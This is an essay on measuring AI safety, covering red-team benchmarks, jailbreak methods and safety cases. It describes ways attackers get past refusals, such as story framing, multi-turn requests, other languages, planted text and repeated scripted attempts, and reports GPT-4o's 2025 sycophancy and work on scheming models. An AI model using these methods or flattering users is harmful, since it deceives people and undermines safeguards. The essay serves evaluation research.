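Whether an incident counts as later would have to depend on when it happened, because the 2021 Maryland arrest was added to the database only in 2026. A random sample from the whole period would still contain clusters like the one from Kosovo, so the researcher should also report results with similar incidents grouped together. The rules for admitting incidents also need to stay fixed, because AIID's inclusion criteria expand over time and a new kind of misfit might appear only because the editors had begun to accept a new kind of report.

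A taxonomy with a subdomain as broad as "lack of capability or robustness" might score very well on the test even if nobody had anticipated the incidents. The researcher could therefore also ask sorters whether the category's definition would have led a developer to write a rule relevant to the incident. The researcher could also slip in a few events that clearly lie outside the taxonomy, to check that sorters are willing to reject a category.

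No published study appears to have tested a taxonomy of AI risks against incident databases. The closest is *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), which tested a taxonomy of responses to risk. MIT researchers had built that taxonomy from 831 measures in 13 published frameworks. The paper compared it with responses described in news stories about 9,705 entries from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor.

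They had to add nine subcategories for responses such as lawsuits, compensation, switching off a feature and denying responsibility. These subcategories received 37% of the labels in AIID and AIAAIC and 42% in the OECD monitor. A developer could have addressed everything in the original taxonomy without considering some of the most commonly reported responses.

The percentages overstate how much the original taxonomy missed, because some of the new subcategories partly overlap with old ones. The press is also more likely to report a lawsuit than an engineer's repair. The original taxonomy was a list of ways to reduce risk, so there was little reason to include denial.

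Popchanovska and colleagues then applied the expanded taxonomy to 50 articles they had not used to build it, and every reported response fitted. This is closer to a test with frozen categories, but they chose the articles by keyword and by hand, and several of the incidents were also in the databases. They describe the result as supportive rather than conclusive.

The MIT repository would be a good subject for a full test. Sorting later incidents into its original August 2024 categories would show whether incidents had begun to require the subdomain for interacting AI systems, which the team has since added. The tracker's language model currently has to choose one category for each incident, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests scoring the relevance of every category instead. A person could then examine any incident that scored low on all of them, since it might not fit the list.

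## What does passing every category of a red-team taxonomy show about an AI model?

Developers look for failures before an AI system's release by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system misbehave. They usually organise the tests by a taxonomy of harms, such as fraud, hate and self-harm, and report how the model did in each category. But people can make the same harmful request in many ways, and a model that refuses one version may comply with another.

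### How a list of harms becomes a pass rate

Testers define each category and write prompts for it. For fraud, a prompt might ask for a message that tricks pensioners into giving away their bank details. The testers send the prompts to the model, and a grader compares each reply with written criteria. The grader is usually another AI model, since a large test produces thousands of replies. The pass rate is the share of replies that meet the criteria.

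AIR-Bench 2024 is a test of this kind, built on the 314 risk types of the AIR 2024 taxonomy. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that its builders took these types from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. Each reply scores 1 if it is a refusal, 0.5 if it is ambiguous and 0 if it gives harmful help.

The test has 5,694 prompts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a report card on AI companies. That is about 18 for each risk type. If those 18 are a random sample and a model refuses them all, a tester can be 95% confident only that it would refuse at least about 85% of similar prompts (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05).

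The average over all 314 types can also stay the same while scores for individual categories change. Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reports a score of 0.93 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in November 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored the same in May 2026. Between the two models, the score for system and operational risks, which include cyberattacks, fell from 0.98 to 0.89, while the score for content safety rose from 0.83 to 0.87.

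The AILuminate tests from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, use a much shorter list of 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, privacy, defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. Version 1.0 of the English safety test has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 secret ones for official results, or about 1,000 secret prompts per hazard. By 2026, the whole AILuminate family had 59,624 prompts and had been used to test 109 models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

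AILuminate grades a model against a reference that combines the two best-performing open models of under 15 billion parameters. A model rated "Good" gives between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable replies as the reference. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists results for 15 systems from 2024. Four were "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". None was "Excellent", which requires fewer than 0.1% unacceptable replies.

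MLCommons acknowledges that its tests cover only the listed hazards and that a good grade means low risk relative to the reference. Each test is one artificial prompt and one reply, so MLCommons left out hazards, such as bias, that show up only in longer conversations or repeated use.

Many models now do well on tests like these. On HELM Safety, another widely used suite, most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* suggests that current benchmarks may be too coarse to separate the leading models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AIR-Bench 2024* page also marks that test as saturated. Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers pointed out that companies with strong scores had still released products that did serious harm.

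### Topics and methods

The categories in AIR-Bench and AILuminate are kinds of harm. A tester also has to choose how to elicit the harmful content from the model. The user might ask directly, wrap the request in a story, spread it over several messages or write in another language. An attacker might also plant instructions in a document the model will read.

Suppose a developer tests four topics and five methods like this:

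| | Direct request | Story | Several messages | Another language | Planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Hate | Tested | – | – | – | – |
| Weapons | Tested | – | – | – | – |
| Privacy | Tested | – | – | – | – |

The developer can truthfully report that the tests cover all 4 topics and all 5 methods, although 12 of the 20 combinations are untested. Direct requests alone would still cover every topic but only 4 combinations. With longer lists, they would leave even more untested. Pairing AIR's 314 risk types with 16 methods would give 5,024 combinations, and direct requests would cover about 6% of them.

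Attackers can also combine methods, for example by telling a story in another language. The four indirect methods in the table can be used alone or together in 15 ways. Counting direct requests as well, the full grid needs 16 columns and 64 cells.

HarmBench, a well-known safety test, contains 400 harmful requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page explains that the original test presented them through 16 methods of attack, whereas the HELM Safety leaderboard puts each request to the model directly. The Future of Life Institute uses the leaderboard's scores but describes HarmBench as a test of "jailbreak resistance", meaning resistance to attempts to get around a model's refusals. GPT-5.5's score of 0.99 is good evidence that it refuses these requests when someone asks plainly, but weak evidence about how it responds to the 16 attacks.

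A system's grade can depend on the test method as well as the hazard. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* tested 39 systems on the same hazards with and without jailbreaks, and 35 scored lower under attack, 29 of them by one level and 6 by two. No system did better than "Good" under attack. The thresholds on the charts imply that the reference system gives unacceptable replies to about 15% of prompts, so a system can be rated "Good" with up to 23%. This version is a draft and does not name the systems.

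Some researchers now include attack methods in the taxonomy. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, use a grid of four targets and six techniques to check whether benchmarks together cover the possible attacks on language models. Such a grid shows which combinations of known targets and techniques are untested. MLCommons (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how they work, arguing that this choice directly determines what a benchmark covers and how evenly it samples.

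### Why an attacker makes the average misleading

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in 19 of a taxonomy's 20 categories and 10% in the last one. Its average refusal rate is about 95%, which describes its behavior fairly if requests are spread evenly across the categories. An attacker who knows about the weak category will use only that one and succeed nine times out of ten. If the attacker publishes the method, the average will stop being accurate for other people's requests too.

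Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. A 99% pass rate may therefore be good enough against accidental misuse of a chatbot but inadequate against someone who uses a script to automate repeated attempts.

For this reason, Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade a risk by its worst result. They give their lowest grade, E, to the early GPT-4 model whose rate of leaking email addresses ranged from 0% to 84% across three tests. An average of 45% would have hidden that the model, though safe against a lazy attacker, was nearly defenceless against a slightly more careful one. They also set a stricter limit for data that a model memorised in training than for data from the conversation, because people whose data was memorised do not know that the model holds it.

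The worst cell's result can be bad luck. If a model fails 5% of the time in all 20 cells and testers use 18 prompts per cell, there is about a 70% chance that at least one cell will show three or more failures, a failure rate of about 17% or higher. Testers should therefore retest the apparently weak cell with new prompts before concluding that the model is weaker there.

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, took another approach in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), ranking four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Cost is a better measure for this purpose than a pass rate because it allows for an attacker who picks the method and keeps trying. But it covers only attacks that the testers knew how to carry out. Attackers can also choose among models, so one company's strong safeguards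 do little to stop them if a competitor's equally capable model is cheap to break.

### What 210 benchmarks leave out

In a paper published in January 2026, Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk each one covers and whether people understand it.

| What the benchmark looks for | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks, with triggers chosen in advance | 170 | 81% |
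| Risks that people expect but do not yet understand well | 33 | 16% |
| Documented problems that safety testers tend to overlook | 5 | 2% |
| Risks that nobody foresaw | 2 | 1% |

A benchmark of the first kind might send a fixed list of jailbreaks. One of the second kind might generate new variations and keep those that work. The third kind includes tests of how a model handles data unlike its training data. Machine learning researchers have long studied this, but safety testers rarely include it. One of the two benchmarks of the last kind has several models interact, and researchers watch for behaviour that no single model shows, such as herding.

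Some imbalance is unavoidable because a benchmark has to give comparable results for different models, which is hard without first deciding what to look for. The 81% becomes a problem when a developer presents a benchmark score as a measure of general safety. Yu and colleagues found explicit descriptions of blind spots in only 34% of the benchmarks.

They also found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail scoring, which gives a crude insult the same weight as usable instructions for a weapon. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels with stronger evidence than the builders' own judgement or an AI model's ratings. 68% use a single prompt and reply, so most could not detect a model that starts complying with harmful requests after ten messages.

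Yu and colleagues make ten proposals. To improve coverage, builders should document what a benchmark leaves out, search more openly for new failures, and treat familiar machine learning problems as safety problems. To assess risk, they should account for how often harmful requests occur in practice, justify their severity scales, and report uncertainty. To improve measurement, they should define the harm they are testing for and whose values the definition reflects, record the exact versions of models and prompts, base tests on real use, and keep revising them with the people affected.

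Models with the same failure rate can differ by a factor of ten in how many harmful replies they produce, depending on how often users send harmful prompts. Suppose two services use models that each fail on 5% of harmful prompts. If one message in 1,000 is harmful on the first service and one in 10,000 on the second, the first will produce 50 harmful replies per million messages and the second 5.

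This calculation is hard to reconcile with another of their suggestions, that developers treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on risk in use and add a safety margin. The first service's failure rate per message is 0.005%, far below the benchmark's 5%. The suggestion makes sense only for the failure rate per harmful request, because real attackers may well succeed more often than the benchmark's prompts.

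Yu and colleagues apply their proposals to AIR-Bench and praise its builders for comparing it with three other benchmarks. The broadest of these covered 71% of the regulatory categories at the third level of AIR's taxonomy, which is one level broader than its 314 risk types. The comparison is useful, but the builders measured coverage against their own taxonomy, and any taxonomy fully covers itself. They say less about risks that regulators and companies have not yet written down.

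### Do good results carry over to untested cases?

Empty cells would matter less if a model that behaves well in the tested cells also behaved well in the empty ones. That depends partly on how the developer got the model to behave well in the tested cells.

In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Other methods generalised better. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out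 how Claude should act and why.

Two models with the same pass rate may differ greatly outside the test, because one may have learned the test's cases and the other may have learned reasons that apply more widely. The pass rate doesn't distinguish between them, so a developer who reports it should also disclose whether the model was trained on cases like those in the test. Keeping test prompts secret is a limited safeguard, because developers can still train on similar ones. MLCommons, for example, has 12,000 secret prompts and 12,000 practice prompts that cover the same hazards in a similar style.

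The experiments come from one company and older models, so they don't show how often this happens elsewhere. Results on different tests give a rougher indication. The Future of Life Institute lists AIR-Bench scores from May 2026 alongside scores on Agent Red Teaming, which measures how well AI agents resist malicious use and planted instructions.

| Model | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | Agent Red Teaming (lower is better) |
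|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 0.94 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.93 | 41.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.86 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.78 | 90.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.77 | 90.1 |

The two weakest models on AIR-Bench are also the weakest under attack, so the scores are somewhat related. But Z.ai's GLM 5.1 has the best AIR-Bench score of the five and does much worse under attack than Claude Opus 4.7, which refused fewer AIR-Bench requests. The tests also cover different topics and use different kinds of tasks, so the attack method may explain only part of the gap.

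### Looking for gaps in the specification

The tests described so far check models against a list of harms. Some AI developers also publish a specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, of how their models should behave. Testers can look for faults in that document too.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from a taxonomy of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. They had AI models write more than 300,000 requests that each set two of these values against each other. In one example, a user wants help charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, and the model has to weigh business success against social equity.

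The researchers gave the requests to 12 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each reply favoured either value. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers treated this disagreement as a warning sign, reasoning that models trained on a clear specification should give similar answers.

To test whether disagreement between models points to problems in a specification, researchers checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. All five broke it on the same request 5 to 13 times as often when the request was one that produced high disagreement. Some of these requests exposed contradictions. For example, under the specification, models should assume that users have good intentions but also avoid helping with harm, and a request with both innocent and dangerous uses can make it impossible to follow both instructions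 fully.

Other requests exposed gaps or vague wording in the specification. Three AI models judging whether replies complied with it agreed only moderately, at 0.42 out of a possible 1. If careful judges cannot agree whether a reply follows a rule, a developer's report that the rule covers the case does little to establish which replies comply.

This method finds faults that a category-by-category check would miss, because two rules can each be sensible alone and still conflict. But the 3,307 values form nearly 5.5 million pairs, so 300,000 requests can reach only about one pair in 18. The method also relies on disagreement between models, so it misses a bad answer that they all give. And the values came from conversations with Claude, so a value that rarely arises there may be missing from the taxonomy.

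### The sycophancy rule that had no test

In April 2025, OpenAI had the opposite problem. Its Model Spec already contained a clear rule against sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them to please them, but its tests did not check that rule. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, refers to the honesty principles in the 11 April version of the Model Spec.

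Two weeks later, on 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI traced the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked helpful. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often reward agreement, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

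The update did well in automated evaluations, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried it by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and had not asked the experts to look for it. It gave the good test results more weight than the experts' vague unease and released the update.

Like Waymo's school-bus violations, this is a failure in the fourth sense. The gap was in the list of tests. The Model Spec covered sycophancy, so an auditor would not have found the gap by comparing it with a catalogue of harms. Comparing the release tests with the Model Spec would have revealed that the sycophancy rule had no corresponding test. That comparison requires no foresight, because both documents already exist inside the company.

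A public benchmark would probably not have caught the problem either. Sycophancy is not among AILuminate's 12 hazards, and a test with one prompt and one reply cannot show a model gradually encouraging someone over weeks. A high refusal rate on AIR-Bench does not protect against sycophancy, because asking for reassurance about a bad decision is not a request that a model should refuse. Sycophancy can still cause serious harm. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's index links it to cases of psychosis and suicide, which the reviewer counts among the largest risks that have materialised.

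OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said it would consider blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when other measurements looked good. Its GPT-5 system card, published that August, had a section on sycophancy, in which the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better).

In October 2025, OpenAI announced two more categories for its standard safety tests: emotional reliance on the model and mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide. Its researchers had been studying emotional reliance before the April update, but their work was not yet part of the tests a model had to pass before release.

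## How much may a safety case conclude from coverage?

A developer who has a rule for every entry in a catalogue and a test for every rule must still decide whether that justifies deploying the system. A safety case is meant to set out the reasons for that decision. Many safety cases argue from a list of hazards, so their strength depends on what coverage of that list can prove.

### The argument over hazards

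Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, draw the simplest version as a diagram. The box at the top claims that the system is safe. Two boxes below it claim that the developer has eliminated hazard A and hazard B, and each has some evidence attached. In full, an argument of this kind needs three premises:

1. The listed hazards are all the hazards that matter.
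2. The developer has dealt with each of them.
3. The risk that remains from all of them together is acceptable.

If all three are true, the system is safe enough for its stated use. Coverage supports only the claim that the developer has dealt with each hazard. The claim about total risk needs a separate calculation, because small risks add up. If fifty hazards each have a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone in a given year, their combined chance is about one in 20,000 a year.

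The diagram has no box for the claim that the list is complete. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a hazard analysis is unlikely to identify every potential hazard.

Published safety case templates usually mention completeness, but often as an assumption. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, covering autonomous systems that use machine learning. In these templates, a system's specific requirements count as complete if the safety analysis behind them adequately covers all identified hazardous situations. A table that matches requirements to known hazards can serve as evidence. According to a note in brackets, this "further assumes" that the developer identified the hazards rigorously and as completely as anyone could expect.

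A separate template then sets out the argument for that assumption. Its suggested evidence includes minutes of review meetings, simulation results, accident reports and proof that the analysts were qualified. Minutes and qualifications show that competent people looked for hazards, but not that they would have noticed a missing one. Bloomfield and colleagues list the difficulty of justifying completeness among the possible objections to their template.

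*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises existing safety cases for the most advanced AI and offers an example of its own. The example's top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the argument for it goes through "identified hazardous events". The listed events are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, deceptive alignment (a model hiding goals its developers did not intend), and "etc". One box represents confidence that the list is complete and relevant, but all the detailed branches concern the two named events. That is reasonable for an illustration. In a real safety case, the developer would have to replace "etc" with the other hazards and give a reason to think that none is missing.

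Developers may have little to include in a safety case about how they identified hazards systematically. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) shows how to make the assumption of complete coverage explicit, using the example of a newly installed light. The argument that the light is OK has three parts, which are that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are each OK. A side-claim must establish that nothing else needs considering. A reviewer then objects that the argument has overlooked some cases, because a light that works today may fail next week.

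The list of parts was correct, but it left out time. In the software that Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby describe, an unanswered objection leaves the side-claim unsupported, and therefore the top claim too. A coverage table for the same light would still show all three parts as covered.

### What full coverage does to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much full coverage should raise confidence that a specification is complete. The answer depends mainly on how often an incomplete specification would achieve full coverage too:

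P(complete, given full coverage) = P(complete) / [P(complete) + P(incomplete) × P(full coverage, if incomplete)]

This version assumes that a complete specification always has full coverage. Suppose there is a 30% chance before the check that the specification is complete.

If the developer wrote the specification from a list and then checks it against the same list, even an incomplete specification will probably pass, because it fails only if somebody skipped an entry. If the chance of an incomplete specification passing is 80%, full coverage raises confidence that the specification is complete from 30% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80), or 35%. If the list is independent and an incomplete specification has only a 10% chance of passing, confidence rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10), or 81%.

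| Catalogue | Chance that an incomplete specification passes | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list the specification was written from | 80% | 30% | 35% |
| An independent list | 10% | 30% | 81% |

In both cases the developer can truthfully report 100% coverage.

These inputs are only illustrative. To measure them instead, researchers would have to follow earlier specifications of the same kind for, say, ten years. The share that never needed another requirement would replace the 30%. Among the rest, the share that had passed the coverage check would replace the 80% or the 10%. This might be possible for lifts, but AI specifications change too quickly to have such a history.

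The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If the specification has a 1% chance of being complete before the coverage check, full coverage of the independent list raises that to only 9%. For a general-purpose AI model, even 1% may be too high.

Covering the whole independent list is good evidence against a large gap in the specification but poor evidence against a small one. Suppose the list consists of 45 failures chosen at random from those that happen in use. A specification that omits 5% of failures would still cover the whole list about 10% of the time (0.95⁴⁵), and one that omits 0.5% would do so about 80% of the time (0.995⁴⁵). A developer can therefore more easily defend a claim that gaps account for less than a stated share of failures than a claim that there are none.

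### What makes the evidence stronger

Coverage is stronger evidence of completeness when an incomplete specification is less likely to cover the whole taxonomy. One way to make this less likely is to have other people compile the taxonomy without seeing the specification. People from another industry or profession are better for this than a second team at the same developer, because they are less likely to overlook the same things.

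A list of failures that happened after the developer finished the specification is better still, because those failures cannot have influenced it.

Fine divisions help because broad entries are easy to cover. Almost any specification for a self-driving car has a rule for "collision with a pedestrian", but far fewer would have one for "pedestrian under the car after a collision". The divisions have to follow differences that affect how the system should behave. Splitting rear-end crashes by the colour of the car in front would make the list longer but no harder to cover.

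The compilers should also publish their residual category and a record of every case that did not fit, since those cases may point to a missing entry.

Checking a specification against a second list raises confidence most when that list differs from the first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that new evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the earlier evidence alone, but unsurprising if the claim were also true. Suppose full coverage of one independent list has raised confidence that the specification is complete to 81%. If an incomplete specification that passed the first list has a 10% chance of passing the second, full coverage of both raises confidence to 98%. If the second list is drawn so heavily from the first that this chance is 70%, confidence rises only to 86%.

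A list also loses much of its value as evidence once the developer has used it to revise the specification. Suppose a specification covers 37 of the 40 entries in an independent list, and the developer then writes three more rules and reports 40 out of 40. The system is probably safer, but because the developer wrote the new rules from the list, the perfect score is weak evidence about other gaps. The first score was more informative because it proved that the specification was incomplete, and three gaps in 40 entries suggest that there are others elsewhere. Developers should therefore publish the first score as well as the last.

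### Confidence in AI safety cases

Even a well-supported claim of completeness is only one part of a safety case, and doubts about the parts add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If the developer were that confident in six components but only 81% confident in the seventh, a claim of completeness, overall confidence would be about 78%.

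A second argument for the same claim may increase confidence in it, but Goodenough and colleagues describe work by Littlewood and Wright showing that such an argument can, in theory, reduce confidence if it casts doubt on parts of the first.

Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Barrett and colleagues also found it hard to produce credible figures, but concluded that trying to produce them improves a safety case. Similarly, the difference between the Bayesian figures above, 35% and 81%, can help a developer decide which list is worth paying for, but neither figure is the probability that a real product is safe.

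*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applied similar reasoning to a published AI safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

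For each body of test results, the reviewers asked whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. The results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show the stealth of the most skilled humans on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. The reviewers reported no probabilities because their estimates would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two people who weighed the evidence valued the process but did not find its outputs directly useful.

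The reviewers got more concrete results by looking for missing hazards. Google DeepMind's safety framework covers misuse, misalignment and AI that speeds up AI research. The reviewers noted that this leaves out mistakes, risks from several AI systems interacting, and combinations such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming. They recommend that reviewers make their own list of routes to harm and compare it with the developer's.

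The safety case assumed that a misaligned model would need exceptional stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. An AI model with similar access could do similar damage through one bad change, deliberate or accidental.

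The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case was meant to address mistakes, or whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide whether to release the model. They attributed the safety case's shortcomings to the state of the field rather than to one company, and praised Google DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough for outsiders to examine.

### The case for catalogues and the case against

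Catalogues are useful even when they are weak evidence of completeness. A regulator can treat one as a minimum and refuse a product that has no rule for a danger that has already killed people. Catalogues also preserve the lessons of accidents after the investigators have retired, and they let a buyer compare two products against the same list. They can expose omissions too. The Danish chemical engineers found another hazard when they used a checklist after two rounds of analysis.

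The main objection is that many coverage checks cannot fail. If the same team writes the list and the specification, decides which entries count as covered and edits both until they match, the table will be full whether or not the system is safe. An incomplete specification then passes 100% of the time, so a pass leaves confidence at 30%. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein say more broadly in *Eliminative Induction* that a successful test is meaningless as evidence until one knows which reason for doubt it removes.

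A full table can also end the search for hazards, because people who already believe a system is safe will readily accept the table as proof. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) quotes the official review of the Nimrod crash, which found that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying.

The objection that a check cannot fail is a strong reason not to treat catalogues as evidence, but a weaker reason not to use them as tools. A check that leads a developer to write three missing rules has made the system safer, even if it adds little confidence that the specification is complete. Comparisons between products are more vulnerable to the objection, because a developer who has studied the list can outscore a competitor who has never seen it, even if the developer's product is no safer.

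A catalogue can preserve mistakes as well as lessons. The American lift code, for example, kept its five-inch limit for some 36 years. If the entry for a rule also records the injury the rule is meant to prevent and the measurements behind it, a later reader is more likely to notice that the rule is wrong.

Whether a list stops people from searching depends on how they use it. People who only had to judge the shortened fault tree missed its gaps, but a printed list helped the Danish engineers find more as they worked through their plant. Reviewers without a catalogue would also stop searching when they ran out of time or ideas. It therefore makes more sense to show reviewers the list after they have searched on their own than to abandon it. Someone other than the developer should decide when the search is over.

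### Treating a missing hazard as a doubt

In an eliminative argument, engineers keep the search open within the safety case itself by writing down the reasons a claim might be false and trying to remove them one by one. Goodenough and colleagues, for example, identify three design faults in a medical device's keypad that could lead to wrong settings: a user may press two keys at once, people may read the markings differently, or one press may register twice.

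The argument then depends on the rule that if the designers have dealt with all the identified faults, the keypad's design will not cause wrong entries. Goodenough and colleagues question this rule because the designers may not have identified every relevant fault. They add this doubt to the diagram as a separate item, so someone has to respond to it.

Engineers can reduce a doubt about completeness but seldom remove it. Diemert and colleagues give the example of a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) whose list of failure modes may be incomplete. Experienced analysts and a systematic method provide some confidence in the list. The engineers record any remaining doubt and tell the people who rely on the system that this doubt is a risk.

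Diemert and colleagues recognise that this method shifts the question of completeness to whether the engineers have thought of all the doubts. Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence as the fraction of identified doubts that have been removed, such as four out of six for the claim that the keypad's markings are clear. This fraction is itself a coverage figure, and an engineer who thinks of fewer doubts can reach a perfect score sooner. Goodenough and colleagues reply that the total matters less than the doubts that remain. In the keypad example, the remaining doubts are whether the people who tried it, and the conditions they tried it in, were typical. A reader who sees those doubts can judge how serious they are more easily than one who sees only "67%".

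### Monitoring and limits on use

Only experience can reduce some doubts about missing hazards. Diemert and colleagues propose that a safety case should include a plan for future evidence, such as field reports, and state how each piece would change confidence. Field reports can also lower confidence, for example by describing an unexpected fault.

Two standards call for monitoring after release. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. Developers link its claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold beyond which a claim no longer holds. One indicator might be how often a car meets an object it cannot classify. ISO 21448, the car industry standard that separates known from unknown scenarios, also allows developers to reduce a risk by restricting where or how a car operates. In their 2021 templates, Bloomfield and colleagues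 suggest similar limits when hazards may differ in a new environment, and a new review of the hazard analysis before deployment there.

Limits on use reduce harm, but they also delay the discovery of unknown hazards. Suppose one such hazard causes a crash every 10 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year will have about five such crashes a year. With 100 cars, the developer can expect one every two years, so two years without a crash would be weak evidence that the hazard does not exist.

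Monitoring is less suitable when even one failure would be unacceptable. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, the developer may learn of it only after an attack, or never trace the attack to the model. Developers must then rely more on restricting who can use the model and what it can do, and they need to set those restrictions before they have any experience to learn from.

### A claim that coverage can support

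A safety case can also claim less. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case states what each step of its argument depends on and what could undo that step. The decision at that stage is whether to fund more work, so the case argues only that the company could argue the agent is safe to deploy after putting the specified controls in place and producing evidence that meets its objectives.

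A claim based on coverage can be just as specific. It should identify the list and who compiled it, explain what "deals with" means, give the first score, and describe what did not fit. It should also state the limits on use and what would make the developer withdraw the claim. The maker of an imaginary delivery robot might write:

> We completed version 3 of our specification on 1 June. Over the next five months, an independent institute that had not seen it collected 300 reported incidents involving other companies' robots in daylight on dry pavements. The institute sorted 293 of them into 120 types of failure. The other seven fitted no type, and we describe them in an annex. When we first compared version 3 with the list, it had a rule for 114 of the 120 types. Two outside reviewers, working separately, agreed that the rule would prevent the injury in 109 of them. We have since added or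 corrected rules for the other 11 types in version 4, which nobody has yet checked against new incidents. We therefore claim that our specification deals with most of the types of failure reported for such robots in these conditions, but not that it is complete. We will operate only in these conditions, and will withdraw this claim if our robots have more than two incidents of an unlisted type in any 10,000 hours of use.
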